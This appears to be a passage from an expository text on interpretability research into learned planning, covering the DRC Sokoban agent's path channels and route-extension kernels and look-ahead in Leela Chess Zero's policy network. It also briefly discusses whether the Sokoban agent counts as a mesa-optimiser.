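A probe can show that the DRC holds a plan, but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied their DRC(3,3) channel by channel in *Interpreting learned search* (2025). Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a small picture of the level. The three layers have 96 channels in all. The researchers watched each channel while the agent played, guessed what it represented, and tested their main guesses by changing activations and weights. The final version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

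### Path channels

They found that 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan, and called these path channels. Twenty mark pushes. For example, a "box right" channel marks the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Ten mark the agent's future moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning. The patterns are often offset from the board by a square or two, and some channels mark a move with a negative number.

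The map of directions that the probes read can hold only one push per square. The path channels can hold more, because some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps ten to fifty. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. A short-term channel marks the push right, and a long-term channel marks the push down. Until the agent makes the first push, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square. After that push, the suppression ends and the long-term "down" channel activates the short-term one.

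The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so the agent-movement channels copy each box's route one square further back. They also build routes that take the agent to the boxes. Four channels then pick out the move marked at the agent's square, and four more spread that move across the board. The small network at the end turns it into an action.

### How a route grows

Routes start in the encoder, the layers that process the board image before the recurrent layers do. For each direction, the encoder's weights detect boxes and targets a few squares away. In a "right" channel, a box activates squares to its right, where it could go, and a target activates squares to its left, where a box could come from. The plan therefore begins as short, unconnected segments at both ends of each route.

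The recurrent layers lengthen these segments using kernels, which are small grids of weights applied at every square. If the path channel for "right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, which extends the route forwards from a box. Another kernel activates it on the square to the left, which extends the route backwards from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan-extension kernels. Turn kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route going down can continue to the right. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route normally turns only where it can't continue straight.

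These weights encode part of the rules of Sokoban, that a box pushed right moves one square right and that the agent may be able to push it again from there. But on their own, the kernels would extend a route through walls and past targets. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features prevent this by adding negative activation at walls, targets and squares next to boxes, which cancels what the extension kernels add.

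The plan also has to shrink as the agent carries it out. When the agent or a box moves onto a new square, the encoder's response has the opposite sign to the plan and cancels the mark for that move.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

In a 3 by 3 block of squares, a box starts in the top left corner and its target is in the bottom right. The middle square is a wall, and walls run along the bottom and right sides of the block. The floor above and to the left is open, so the agent can get behind the box wherever it needs to. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

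The two routes first differ at the box's square, where one needs "down" and the other "right". Suppose "down" starts there with an activation of 0.52 and "right" with 0.48. At each tick from the third onward, each direction's new activation is twice its old activation minus the other direction's old activation, kept between 0 and 1. The numbers and the rule are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

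| Tick | What happens | "Down" at the box | "Right" at the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The encoder marks both directions at the box, "right" on the square left of the target, and "down" on the square above the target | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Every segment grows by one square, and the segments of each route meet at its corner | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | The two directions inhibit each other | 2 × 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.56 | 2 × 0.48 − 0.52 = 0.44 |
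| 4 | The gap widens | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 5 | "Down" wins | 1 | 0 |
| 6 onwards | The right-then-down route fades, starting from the box | 1 | 0 |

After the second tick, the network represents both complete routes at once. The rule triples the difference between the two directions at every tick, so even a tiny initial advantage decides the outcome within a few ticks. Researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

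In the real network, extension and inhibition happen together at every tick and in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths and found both active by the second tick. On the sixth tick, "down" finished suppressing "right" at the box's square because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. Only the short-term channels inhibit one another this way, so plans for later pushes are left undisturbed.

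The network usually finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to connect, and it does not seem to compare their lengths separately. In another level, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the starting hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with the higher activation and the network erased the shorter. When the longer route instead started three squares from the target and the shorter started two squares away, the shorter route won.

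### Erasing a dead end

The extension kernels carry negative as well as positive activation, which lets the network abandon a route. On a 20 by 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. The linear kernels are stronger, so it went straight, hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall.

At that wall the activation became strongly negative. The extension kernels spread the negative values back towards the junction, erasing the route. This weakened the straight option at the junction and released the other direction from inhibition. A new route grew from there and met the one coming from the box. To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values around the second wall to positive ones. The network then kept the bad route and extended it through the wall.

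They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when a square in the plan lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers note that negative values in the short-term channels also come from inhibition between directions and from signals that help the agent avoid jamming boxes. There is therefore good evidence that backtracking from dead ends explains changes to distant parts of the plan, but it explains only some of the changes to the next few moves.

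This mechanism gives a concrete reason why thinking steps help. A route that looks good near the box may fail ten squares away, and the kernels have to pass that information back before it can change the first push.

### Evidence that these channels hold the plan

Researchers can mislabel channels when they judge them from pictures, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested what happens when channels lose their memory. At every step, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory. The channels could still do short calculations but could not carry information over from earlier steps.

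| Channels that lost their memory | Number of channels | Reduction in solve rate, medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Even with 37 channels in each group, removing memory from path channels did about four times as much damage as removing it from the others, so group size alone does not explain the difference. The remaining 10.5% is not negligible. Some of the 21 unlabeled channels seem to matter on difficult levels, where they may strengthen or weaken routes for unknown reasons.

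The researchers also rewrote the channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often this made the agent switch to an action they had chosen.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
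| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are weak evidence of planning, because those channels are the last stage before the output. The score for box-movement channels is stronger evidence, since those channels mark pushes well in advance, but it is only slightly higher than the score for the earlier probe, which used the same channels.

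To test whether their findings were an accident of one network's training, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and wrote a program to label their channels by how accurately each one predicted future moves. On the original network, the program's box and agent labels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each new network, both short-term and long-term, although one network had only two long-term channels. All four had plan-extension kernels, and most had clear inhibition between directions. The same arrangement thus tends to reappear when this design learns Sokoban. The check compared labels and weights but did not repeat the memory test or cover other kinds of network.

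Saved copies of the original network show when the inhibition developed. The researchers compared the average weight connecting a direction to itself, w_self, with the average weight connecting it to other directions, w_cross:

(w_self − w_cross) / (|w_self| + |w_cross|)

The result is +1 if directions reinforce themselves and inhibit each other, and −1 if they do the opposite. It was about −1 early in training, when all these weights were close to zero, and reached +1 after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. This change happened within the first 70 million training steps, when most of the benefit from thinking steps arose.

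The account does not yet explain how the agent decides to leave one box halfway and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### Does the DRC search?

Bush and colleagues had already described this process from changes in the probes' readings from tick to tick. They saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. They also saw the agent drop a blocked direct route for a longer one, and change which target it planned to use for a box. They concluded that the agent had learned something resembling parallel search from both ends. Analysis of the weights confirms that routes grow from both ends, but researchers still dispute whether this amounts to search.

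In their 2024 paper on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not explicitly search. They saw the plan change, but did not find two plans present at once or a mechanism for choosing between them. They also looked for a value attached to each plan. Probes that read a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the network's value output, but probes that read single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and their readings showed no pattern that matched competing plans.

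A probe given only each channel's average over the board did almost as well as the one that read the whole layer. The network therefore probably predicts value by counting the squares the agent will step on, which requires only one plan. Finally, the paper cites the weak match between thinking steps and the effort of an A* search.

The later work considerably weakens this case against search. In the two-route level, the network represents two plans at once, and the inhibition between directions is a mechanism for choosing between them. The mismatch with A* is not strong evidence against search in general, because A* searches through arrangements of the whole board while the DRC extends routes box by box. There is little reason to expect the same levels to be difficult for both. The question of value remains open.

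Comparing the DRC with MCTS shows where the disagreement lies:

| | MCTS in AlphaZero and MuZero | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates kept | A tree of positions, with visit counts and average values for the moves | Overlapping marks for alternative routes, which inhibition reduces to one |
| Evaluation | A predicted return for each new position, averaged along the path to it | The strength of the activation along a route |
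| Transition model | The exact rules, or a learned function that takes a state and an action | Kernels that extend a route to the next square, and negative activation at obstacles |
| Stopping | A set number of simulations | Routes stop at obstacles and targets; the agent acts every three ticks, whether or not the plan is complete |

MCTS can return to a move it has explored little because it keeps that move's statistics. In the DRC, the representation of a rejected route fades, so the network has to build that route again if the chosen route later fails.

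The larger difference between the trained network and explicit search is what each evaluates. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) program for Sokoban that used the exact rules. Its value network evaluated complete boards and was trained on 100 million examples from an agent that solved close to 60% of levels. The program also kept tables to make use of different move sequences leading to the same board. After searching, it played the move with the highest average value.

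The DRC's path channels hold routes for individual boxes on the current board, rather than future boards like these. This can go wrong when boxes depend on each other. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. A search through complete boards would find that the second box cannot enter an occupied square. With thinking steps, the DRC solves most levels with the corridor trap, so it must take some account of how boxes interact, but the known mechanism does not fully explain how.

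Each side's conclusion depends on its definition. Bush and colleagues require that the agent evaluate its plans, which was the hardest condition to test. Negative activation at a wall amounts to a prediction that a push will fail, and it removes the plan that depends on that push. The DRC meets this definition of planning, which does not require it to rank alternatives.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search more strictly, because they also require selecting the plan with the highest predicted value. The DRC generates several partial plans and selects one, but it meets this definition only if activation strength counts as a predicted value.

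The activations in the network's path channels indicate whether a route is likely to connect, but they are a poor guide to how much reward it will bring. Taufeeque and colleagues call these channels analogous to a value function. The comparison is reasonable, since the activation drops when a route turns out to be impossible, the drop spreads along the route, and the strongest direction wins. But a value in reinforcement learning predicts reward, and every extra step reduces reward. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one, and in the level with two equal paths, a fixed difference in weights decided the result.

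The researchers' own wording reflects this uncertainty. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, lists "sort of a value function" among the findings. The conference paper's abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm", and the paper's title no longer mentions search or a value function.

The evidence supports calling this a search for routes, in which the network tries paths for each box, drops those that fail and settles on one. It does not show the network searching through future game positions, as AlphaZero and MuZero do. A route search can find a winding path the network has never seen, but it has no general way to compare complete solutions that move the boxes in different orders.

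### Is the agent a mesa-optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser is a system that is produced by an optimisation process, such as neural network training, and that optimises for a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. The concept matters to AI safety researchers because the learned goal may differ from the one the designers rewarded.

In 2024, researchers at FAR AI applied the term to the DRC in a forum post, *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*. Their evidence at that stage was behavioural, mainly pacing and the benefit of thinking steps. A commenter objected that the original definition requires "internally searching through a search space", and asked whether the extra time might simply allow more complex processing of the current board, as in a deeper network. The analysis of the weights partly answers this question. The extra ticks do act like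 extra layers, and those layers extend routes and erase failed ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues now consider it settled that such an agent exists, and they present theirs as an example. They also argue that its goal differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. Training deducts 0.1 points per step, but a route's strength in the path channels does not reflect its length. The probes showed that the value output does reflect the number of steps, but the agent does not use that output when it acts.

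This claim needs a broad definition of optimising, because the network's choice of route depends only loosely on how good the route is. It also needs a broad definition of a goal, because the aim of connecting boxes to targets is built into the kernels, and the researchers have not found a separate representation of it that they could replace with another.

A simpler network shows how little the label may imply. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR AI project on a network that solves loop-free mazes. The network works inwards from the ends of the passages. If every branch leading into a junction is a dead end, it marks the junction as a dead end too, and if any branch leads to a goal, it keeps the junction open. The passages that stay open form the path.

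The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to make it much use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers. The DRC has a harder problem to solve and can revise its choices, but its known goals are nearly as narrow. If the DRC is a mesa-optimiser, researchers can largely read its goal from the weights, and it offers little evidence about systems that can take on many different goals.

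## Look-ahead inside chess networks, and how it is overridden

Unlike the DRC, which learned to build routes from reward alone, the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero learned from search. Earlier Leela networks played the training games using MCTS, and the new network learned to predict how the search had divided its visits among the moves. Any look-ahead inside it is therefore evidence of what a network can learn from a search program, but not that reward alone would produce look-ahead in chess.

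### One pass over 64 squares

The Leela network that researchers have studied most is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square of the board, and 24 attention heads in every layer move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much one square takes from the other. An attention head can carry information across the whole board in one step, whereas a convolution in the DRC reaches only neighbouring squares. Unlike the DRC, Leela's network has no recurrence. It runs its layers once per move, so it cannot use extra time to continue a calculation.

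To score a move, the network combines the final lists of numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

### Testing whether a future move matters

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Only the rook's move, the third counting both players' moves, justifies giving up the knight.

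Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test how much each square mattered. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the solution. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the corrupted run. If this lowered the probability of the right move, the network's output relied on information stored at that square in that layer.

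A crude change to the board would disturb everything in the network at once. The researchers therefore chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely affected a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. Such changes would leave simple rules of thumb mostly unaffected.

Damage here means the drop in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In the early layers, patching the corrupted square did the most damage, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, patching the landing square of the first move did the most damage, because the network uses that square to score the move. In between, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the remaining squares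 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, then moves much of the information from the third move's square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single attention weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Removing this one typically did more damage than removing the other 4,095 in the same head together.

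Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from reading the move's landing square, leaving the link to its starting square intact. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

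Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. It takes the activations at the first move's landing square, h₁, and at each candidate square y, h_y, and scores the candidate by

(U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where U and V are grids of learned weights and c is a constant. After layer 12, the probe picked the right landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe has about 49,000 weights, far more than the 160 of a one-square Sokoban probe, so its accuracy alone would be weaker evidence that the network has already worked out the move. The interventions on L12H12 and the piece heads supply the evidence that the network uses it.

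### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. To be kept, a puzzle had to be one where the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, because the third move is predictable only when the reply is.

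The results therefore come from difficult positions that Leela solves and in which one line of play is nearly forced. They do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, where a rule of thumb may be enough. The filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing the special weight in L12H12 did less damage than removing the rest of that head.

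### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The fifth move's square often affected the choice of the first move. The seventh move's effect was small, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better from this network than from a random one. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A search program can look further ahead if it has more time, but this network always has 15 layers.

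How much a future move matters depends on the kind of exchange. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters least when the player's next move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found this order for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move in some of these exchanges, and is most active when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that don't end in checkmate.

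The network thus seems to reuse the same mechanism at different depths, which would be odd if it had only memorised typical three-move combinations. But it treats some kinds of exchange differently from others, whereas a search program applies the rules in the same way to all of them. Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Patching the square of a separate opponent's reply (the second or fourth move) had little direct effect, even though probes could read those moves well. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much attention, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

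### Looking ahead and comparing

Look-ahead does not require comparing lines. Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line per puzzle and did not claim that Leela compares several.

Cruz looked for positions with two plausible lines of play. The network had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30% and predict the rest of each line with high confidence. Neither line could involve checkmate, and the important squares had to differ between the two lines. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. When Cruz patched the activations at the square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore represents moves from both lines at once, and the later move in each line affects which first move it chooses.

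Patching could raise a move's probability without the network comparing that move's outcome with another's. The network turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of all the others. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.4 and the remaining moves share 0.1. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, B's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.4/e, or about 0.15, and A's probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1), or about 0.67.

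L12H12 mostly handles each line separately. In the two-line puzzles, it carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* similarly reports that, in a newer Leela network, the computations supporting different candidate moves run largely in parallel. But in positions that Cruz built by hand with two ways to force checkmate, L12H12 also linked squares from different lines. The network sometimes chose neither checkmate, even when the position was fairly simple.

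In the DRC, marks for different directions inhibit each other until one route remains. In the known parts of Leela's mechanism, several lines can each raise the score of their own first move, and the network picks the move with the highest score. This counts as comparing plans only if the scores reflect where the lines lead. If they reliably did, the network would never choose a quiet move over a line it had followed to checkmate.

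### Right moves that disappear

Such lines do lose. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens to read a set of move probabilities from each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would have added and sent the result to the normal output stage. They number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

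Playing strength increased with depth, though unevenly. Policies read from layers 5 to 10 were rated around 1,000 to 1,100, layer 13 reached 1,670 and the full network 2,268. But many puzzles had the right answer at some earlier layer and the wrong one at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen:

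| Probabilities after | Queen captures on f1 | Queen goes back to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The first row shows that a correct move in an intermediate layer may be right only by chance. The network is very unlikely to have found the checkmate in its first layer, and early layers favour captures in general.

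Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. They applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues, but chose puzzles that an earlier layer solved and the full network failed. They also required the network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This gave 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the same filters and were solved by the full network.

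The look-ahead machinery was working in most of the unsolved puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where the test was possible. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the example above, removing the one weight in L12H12 reduced the queen capture's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so that probability depended on look-ahead.

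A stricter test is whether the intermediate answer itself depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the single weight in L12H12 cost the right move its first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Removing the most heavily used other weight in each of the two heads had the same effect in only 7.5%. The first two percentages are lower bounds on how often the answer depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other paths. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for many of the forgotten solutions, but rules of thumb may have produced some of the rest.

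In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads had run. The layer's final component, a feed-forward network that processes each square separately, then ranked another move above it.

### A preference for safe moves

The forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and most begin with a check or a capture. In 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safety, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

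They measured safety using four terms from the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish, covering the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. For each layer, they averaged how much its preferred moves would change these terms. Later layers favored moves that did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and less to attack.

To test whether this change causes the forgetting, they steered the network against it. They calculated which direction in the activations makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, using positions from ordinary computer games. They then changed the activations h at every square to

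h′ = h + α · m · v

where v is that direction, scaled to length 1, m is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, which makes the network care less about the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random directions helped much less. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It must therefore do more than recover answers the network had already found, perhaps by making risky moves more likely in general. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of an override than the recovery rate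 alone.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether "safety" simply meant avoiding captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that distinguish these moves more sharply tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms worked better than expected from this relationship. Steering in layer 2 was nearly as effective as in layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that layer 2 steering recovered, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, so the early change had mainly weakened the later override.

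*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* analyses one position in which the newer Leela network has a similar weakness. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. The paper traces the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, though they ran the causal experiments on only one.

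The final layer still helps overall, adding about 600 rating points. Puzzles are unusual because they always contain a winning move, often a risky one, so a network that gave less weight to threats might solve more puzzles but play worse games. This happened to the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzles alone. They conjecture that their self-play training restores the rank of overridden moves, as steering does while the network runs.

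### What search adds

The network does not appear to have learned to avoid these moves from the search that produced its training targets. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solutions.

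The positions where a preference for safety wrongly overrides the network's look-ahead probably never came up in training. The network uses the same weights for every position, and training rewards it for matching the search's choices closely on average. A general preference for safety can therefore be useful even if it gives the wrong move in rare positions, and nothing in the network checks whether the current position is one of them.

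A search program makes that check by trying the move. Leela's value output gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen captures on f1 and 99.8% after. Across the forgotten puzzles, the average chance of winning is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. In 97% of them, the value output is higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. The network's values can therefore correct its policy output, as in the earlier example with moves A and B.

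Under the selection rule described earlier, this can take very little search. Suppose, to simplify, that untried moves start with the same value as the losing moves already tried. Among moves of equal value, the search picks the one with the highest prior divided by one plus its number of visits. It runs 12 simulations through the three moves with higher priors, including six through the queen's retreat, and tries the capture on the 13th. The capture's value is so much higher that the search also picks it for the next six simulations. After 19 simulations, the capture has seven visits and the retreat has six, so the program plays the checkmate.

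Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's actual search with different limits on the number of positions it could examine. They also tried a version that took its move priors from layer 13, before the final layer could override them. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the program played the right first move:

| Positions allowed | Forgotten puzzles, normal priors | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 priors | Solved puzzles, layer 13 priors |
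|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With normal priors, the program got at least 99.98% of the solved puzzles right at every limit. The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the forgotten puzzles. Searching eight positions recovered more than half of them, but because of the override, the search needed more positions to reach the same result than it did with the priors from layer 13.

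Trying a move in search helps only if the network evaluates the resulting position correctly. The search used for training missed the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, and in most of those the value output rated the position after the right move as lost.

Inside the network, a future checkmate adds to the score of the move that leads to it, but a general preference for safety can outweigh that increase. The search program starts with the same preference in its priors, but the values of the positions it reaches can override that preference.

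## Finding routes that training did not show

In the forgotten chess puzzles, the network had ranked the right move first at some layer, and the search only had to restore it. It is harder to find a route that the agent has never taken, or one that has become the best only because the surroundings changed.

### A detour

Suppose an agent starts at S and has to reach a goal. One route runs S–A–Goal and the other S–B–C–Goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, all other moves give nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. From A the agent can enter the goal on its next move, so A has a value of 1 and choosing A at S is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the other route, C has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0.9, so choosing B at S is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that has learned these values goes to A.

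Now a wall closes the passage between A and the goal, and the only way out of A is back to S. An agent that acts on stored values still has 0.9 for A and 0.81 for B, so it walks into the dead end. Only experience can correct these values, and if the agent adjusts them a little at a time, as most learning methods do, it may go to A several times before it switches to B.

Some agents store more than values. A successor representation records, for each choice, how often the agent can expect to visit every place afterwards, with later visits discounted. At S it contains these numbers:

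| Choice at S | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

To value a choice, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward for entering it, then adds the results. It can therefore respond to a changed reward without new learning. If entering C starts to give a reward of 0.5, the value of B becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26, and the agent immediately switches to B. The wall, however, changes the visits that follow a choice. The 0.9 in the first row describes a journey that is no longer possible, but the agent can't detect this from the rewards, so it still goes to A.

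An agent that recomputes the values from the new map gets the right answer on its first attempt. C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and S is worth 0.81. From A the agent has to go back to S, so A is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and choosing A at S is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. Choosing B is still worth 0.81, so the agent chooses B.

The weights of a policy network do not change after training, so one might expect it to behave like the agent with stored values. It would, if its weights held one number for each place. But a network that receives the map as input can use its weights to hold a procedure for working the numbers out. Suppose that every pass through its layers applies this rule at every place x:

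new v(x) = max over open neighbours y of [ r(y) + 0.9 × old v(y) ]

Here r(y) is the reward for entering y, and the goal keeps a value of 0 because the episode ends there. With the wall in place and all values starting at 0, the passes give:

| Pass | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 1 |

After two passes, choosing B at S is worth 0.81 and choosing A is worth 0, so the network already picks B. The fourth pass gives the exact value for A, 0.656. With the original map as input and the same rule and weights, two passes give 0.9 for A and 0.81 for B.

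Training does not necessarily produce such a rule. A network might instead learn that the exit towards A is usually the good one, which would work well until the wall appeared. Even the correct rule fails if the map does not show the wall, or if the network runs too few passes for the information to reach S. It therefore matters whether a test changes a level's layout, its size, or the rules for what moves do.

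### New layouts

The ordinary Boxoban test already requires new routes. Guez and colleagues report that the unfiltered training and test levels do not overlap, and the DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. A trained network can therefore find routes that did not occur in training, without a search program, as long as the boards come from the same generator as its training boards.

How well a trained network finds new routes depends on the variety of its training. When Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 levels, the networks solved fewer levels than those trained on larger sets, even among those 1,000. The researchers suspect that a large set includes enough easy levels to help the agent progress to harder ones, while an agent trained on a small set may get stuck. They also trained networks to copy an expert's moves, which removes the need to discover solutions. The DRC(3,3)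 and the smaller DRC(1,1) then made similar errors on small training sets, but the DRC(3,3) did better on new levels. Its advantage on new levels therefore does not come only from exploring more successfully during training.

Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. In one example, the agent plans to push a box straight down onto a target. After the first step, the researchers add a wall that blocks the way. Over the next few steps, the probes detect a new plan to push the box left, down and then right to the same target. This is very close to the detour from S, because the network produces a different route when the board changes, even though its weights are fixed. It also has to discard the old plan, which is still in its hidden state when the wall appears.

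The network found a new route in all five examples of this kind. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network changed its plan in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for alternatives.

The path channels probably explain the difference. A new wall adds negative activation, which erases the old route, but when a wall disappears, the old route remains and suppresses alternative routes. In the first example, such an agent would switch to B when the passage from A closed, but it might keep using B after the passage reopened and reach the goal one step later than necessary. An agent that recomputed every value at each step would return to A.

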